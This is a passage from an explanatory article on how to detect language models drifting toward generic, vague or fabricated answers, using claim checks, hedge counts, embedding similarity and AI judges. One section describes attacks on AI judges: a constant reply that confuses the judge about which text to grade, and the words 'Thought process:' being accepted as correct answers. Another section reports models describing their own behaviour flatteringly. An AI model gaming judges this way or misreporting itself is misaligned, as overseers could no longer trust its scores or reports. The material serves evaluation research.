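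The density of verifiable claims depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Song and colleagues found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's stories, 1.71 in its simple explanations and 2.31 in its continuations of nonfiction books. A slightly different mix of prompts could therefore change density more than training does.

Searches seldom prove a claim false. When people checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8%, and left the rest unsettled. Some claims were too general to check, such as one about "a systematic review" that it didn't identify. Vagueness can therefore lower the share of supported claims, although a vague claim is more likely to be true. A developer should have people read a sample of the unsupported claims to find out which are false.

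VeriScore doesn't count advice or opinions, so it would find no claim in "Stay at the insurance company." It also doesn't weight claims by how many bits of information they contain. A model's advice could therefore become much vaguer with little change in density. The matching test is more likely to detect this.

Web searches can't verify claims about the user either. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives models a few facts about a person and asks for things like a description of the person's home or a guess at what causes them stress. An AI judge then extracts every claim about the person and checks it against those facts. The same check could catch an answer that tells someone with a startup offer that they thrive under pressure, when they never said so.

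Claim checking is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. At that rate, checking 200 such answers from each of two checkpoints one at a time would take about 11 hours. The paper also describes a faster version.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Counting all hedges together can hide an important improvement. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions before and after training and gets 60 right each time:

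| Checkpoint | Hedges on 60 right answers | Hedges on 40 wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 (20%) | 8 (20%) | 20 |
| After | 2 (3%) | 18 (45%) | 20 |

The total number of hedges hasn't changed, but they have become far more useful. Before training, 40% of both hedged and unhedged answers were wrong. Afterwards, 90% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 28% of unhedged ones. If hedges instead increased on right and wrong answers alike, the added caution wouldn't help readers identify which answers to doubt.

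In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), eight of nine models used significantly more hedged or deferential language when they personalized their replies. A test that counts every hedge as a sign of generic writing might therefore penalize the answers that best fit the user.

### Similarity across prompts

A model that answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks for Australia's capital is repetitive but not generic. One that gives the same advice to ten people in different situations is generic. Similarity among answers to *different* prompts is therefore the relevant measure. A program converts each answer into an embedding, e, and calculates

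similarity = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers to different prompts

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured the variety of a small Llama model's summaries in both ways, using 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. They found no meaningful differences in answers to general instructions, possibly because those answers are longer and most of the measures are sensitive to length.

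Embeddings also capture only part of what people mean by similarity. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how close 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Embeddings of whole answers correlated with these ratings at 0.42, and comparing the answers sentence by sentence raised this to 0.61. Two answers about job offers can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even if they give opposite advice.

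Comparing answers sentence by sentence can also show what they have in common. If the repeated sentences are mostly greetings and offers of further help, the repetition does little harm, but if they contain the advice itself, the answers are becoming generic. The method that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data could also help developers compare pairs of answers from before and after training and find differences they hadn't thought to look for.

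### The score a constant reply earns

The most generic model possible gives the same reply to every prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) called this a "null model" and used it to attack benchmarks that rely on AI judges. Their first attempts, fixed replies containing only self-praise, won under 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. They then designed a reply that confused the judge about which text to evaluate, and its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model.

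That attack exploited a technical weakness, so it doesn't show that the judge favored generic advice. Other judges have given credit to replies with almost no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), some open models accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer 60–90% of the time, while judges trained to reject such replies almost never accepted them.

A developer could adapt the idea to test for generic answers by using the same honest reply for every prompt: "It depends on your situation. Consider your goals, weigh the pros and cons, and talk to someone you trust." The judge would compare this reply with a real answer to each of the 200 prompts. If the generic reply won more than a few comparisons, the developer would have reason to distrust that judge's other verdicts.

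A subtler version uses the model's own answers. The reward model scores each answer on the prompt it was written for and on the other nine prompts in the set, which takes only 2,000 scores. If the judge in the matching test can usually identify the right prompt, the answers are specific. If the reward model still scores them almost as high on the wrong prompts, the reward does little to keep them specific.

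### When models describe themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied similar logic to models' descriptions of their own behavior. A model might say that it rarely gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. Any assistant could say this, so the statement may be no more informative than one of Forer's.

They measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine tests, including tests of flattery, bias and lying under pressure. Each test had many conditions. In the flattery test, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and they recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer on that subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then those of "capable AI agents in general." The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's behavior.

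| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Asking about the model itself gave no better predictions than asking about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact questions, the difference was small enough to be chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did even better, at +0.35, although averaging tends to remove random errors. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers separately, they correlated with its own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25.

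The models also described themselves flatteringly. Models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when a high rate would be harmful. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves.

These self-descriptions are close to Barnum statements, but the study doesn't show that preference training produced them, because it didn't compare models before and after that training. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the models learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants. The most useful part of the study for detecting drift is its design, which counts a description as specific only if it predicts its subject better than a generic description does.

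They also measured how much of the reliable variation in behavior was particular to one model. On the academic questions it was only about 4%, because all the models found the same subjects hard. On some tests of following rules while acting as an agent, it was as high as 97%. A generic prediction is a failure only when this share is high.

### False alarms

Some prompts should get nearly the same answer from everyone. If ten people ask about the benefits of exercise without saying anything about themselves, the developer can learn nothing from a low matching score. The judge's score on the expert answers used to check each set of prompts is a realistic maximum. If the judge can match only 65% of those answers, a model that scores 64% has little room to improve.

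Deliberate caution can also look like a drift toward generic answers. *RLCD* (2023) reports that a small model's answers to harmful prompts became less varied partly because it often refused in similar words, and many of those refusals were correct. An answer can also become less specific because the model leaves out a year it can't support and says only that an agreement was signed in Geneva. Developers should therefore analyze prompts that call for refusal or caution separately from other prompts.

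Greater accuracy can also make answers more alike, because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. They found that 38% of the overall loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Changes in length affect nearly every measure. A longer answer gives the judge more clues for matching it to a prompt, so if answers shrink from 200 words to 100, the matching score may fall even though each sentence is as specific as before. Repeating the test on only the first 100 words of each answer would help show whether length caused the drop, though it favors models that put their main point first.

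An AI judge may also share the bias the developer is looking for. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, AI judges chose vague answers more often than people did, so such judges might miss a drift toward vagueness or even score it as progress. It is safer to give judges tasks with checkable results, such as matching answers or finding claims, and to have people repeat a sample of them. Counterfactual pairs with a known difference in specificity can show whether a judge notices the difference.

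### Reading the measures together

No single measure can identify the cause of a change. The patterns in the table follow from how the measures work, and nobody has tested them on models with a known fault. The table omits the constant reply because that reply tests the judge rather than the checkpoint.

| What the pattern suggests | Matching score | Claims per 100 words | Share of claims that are true | Hedges | Similarity across prompts |
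|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Falls | Falls | Steady or higher | Could go either way | Rises |
| Padding with true but irrelevant facts | Falls | Steady or higher | Steady or higher | Little change | Rises |
| Fabrication | Steady or higher | Rises | Falls | Fewer on wrong answers | Little change |
| Better calibration | Little change | Steady or slightly lower | Steady or higher | Fewer on right answers, more on wrong ones | Little change |
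| Indiscriminate hedging | Little change | Slightly lower | Little change | More on right and wrong answers | Slightly higher |
| Mere brevity | Steady at equal length | Steady or higher | Little change | Little change | Little change at equal length |
| Stock greetings and closings | Little change | Slightly lower | Little change | Little change | Rises, mainly in first and last sentences |
| Deliberate caution | Falls only on risky prompts | Falls only on risky prompts | Steady or higher | More on risky prompts | Rises only on risky prompts |
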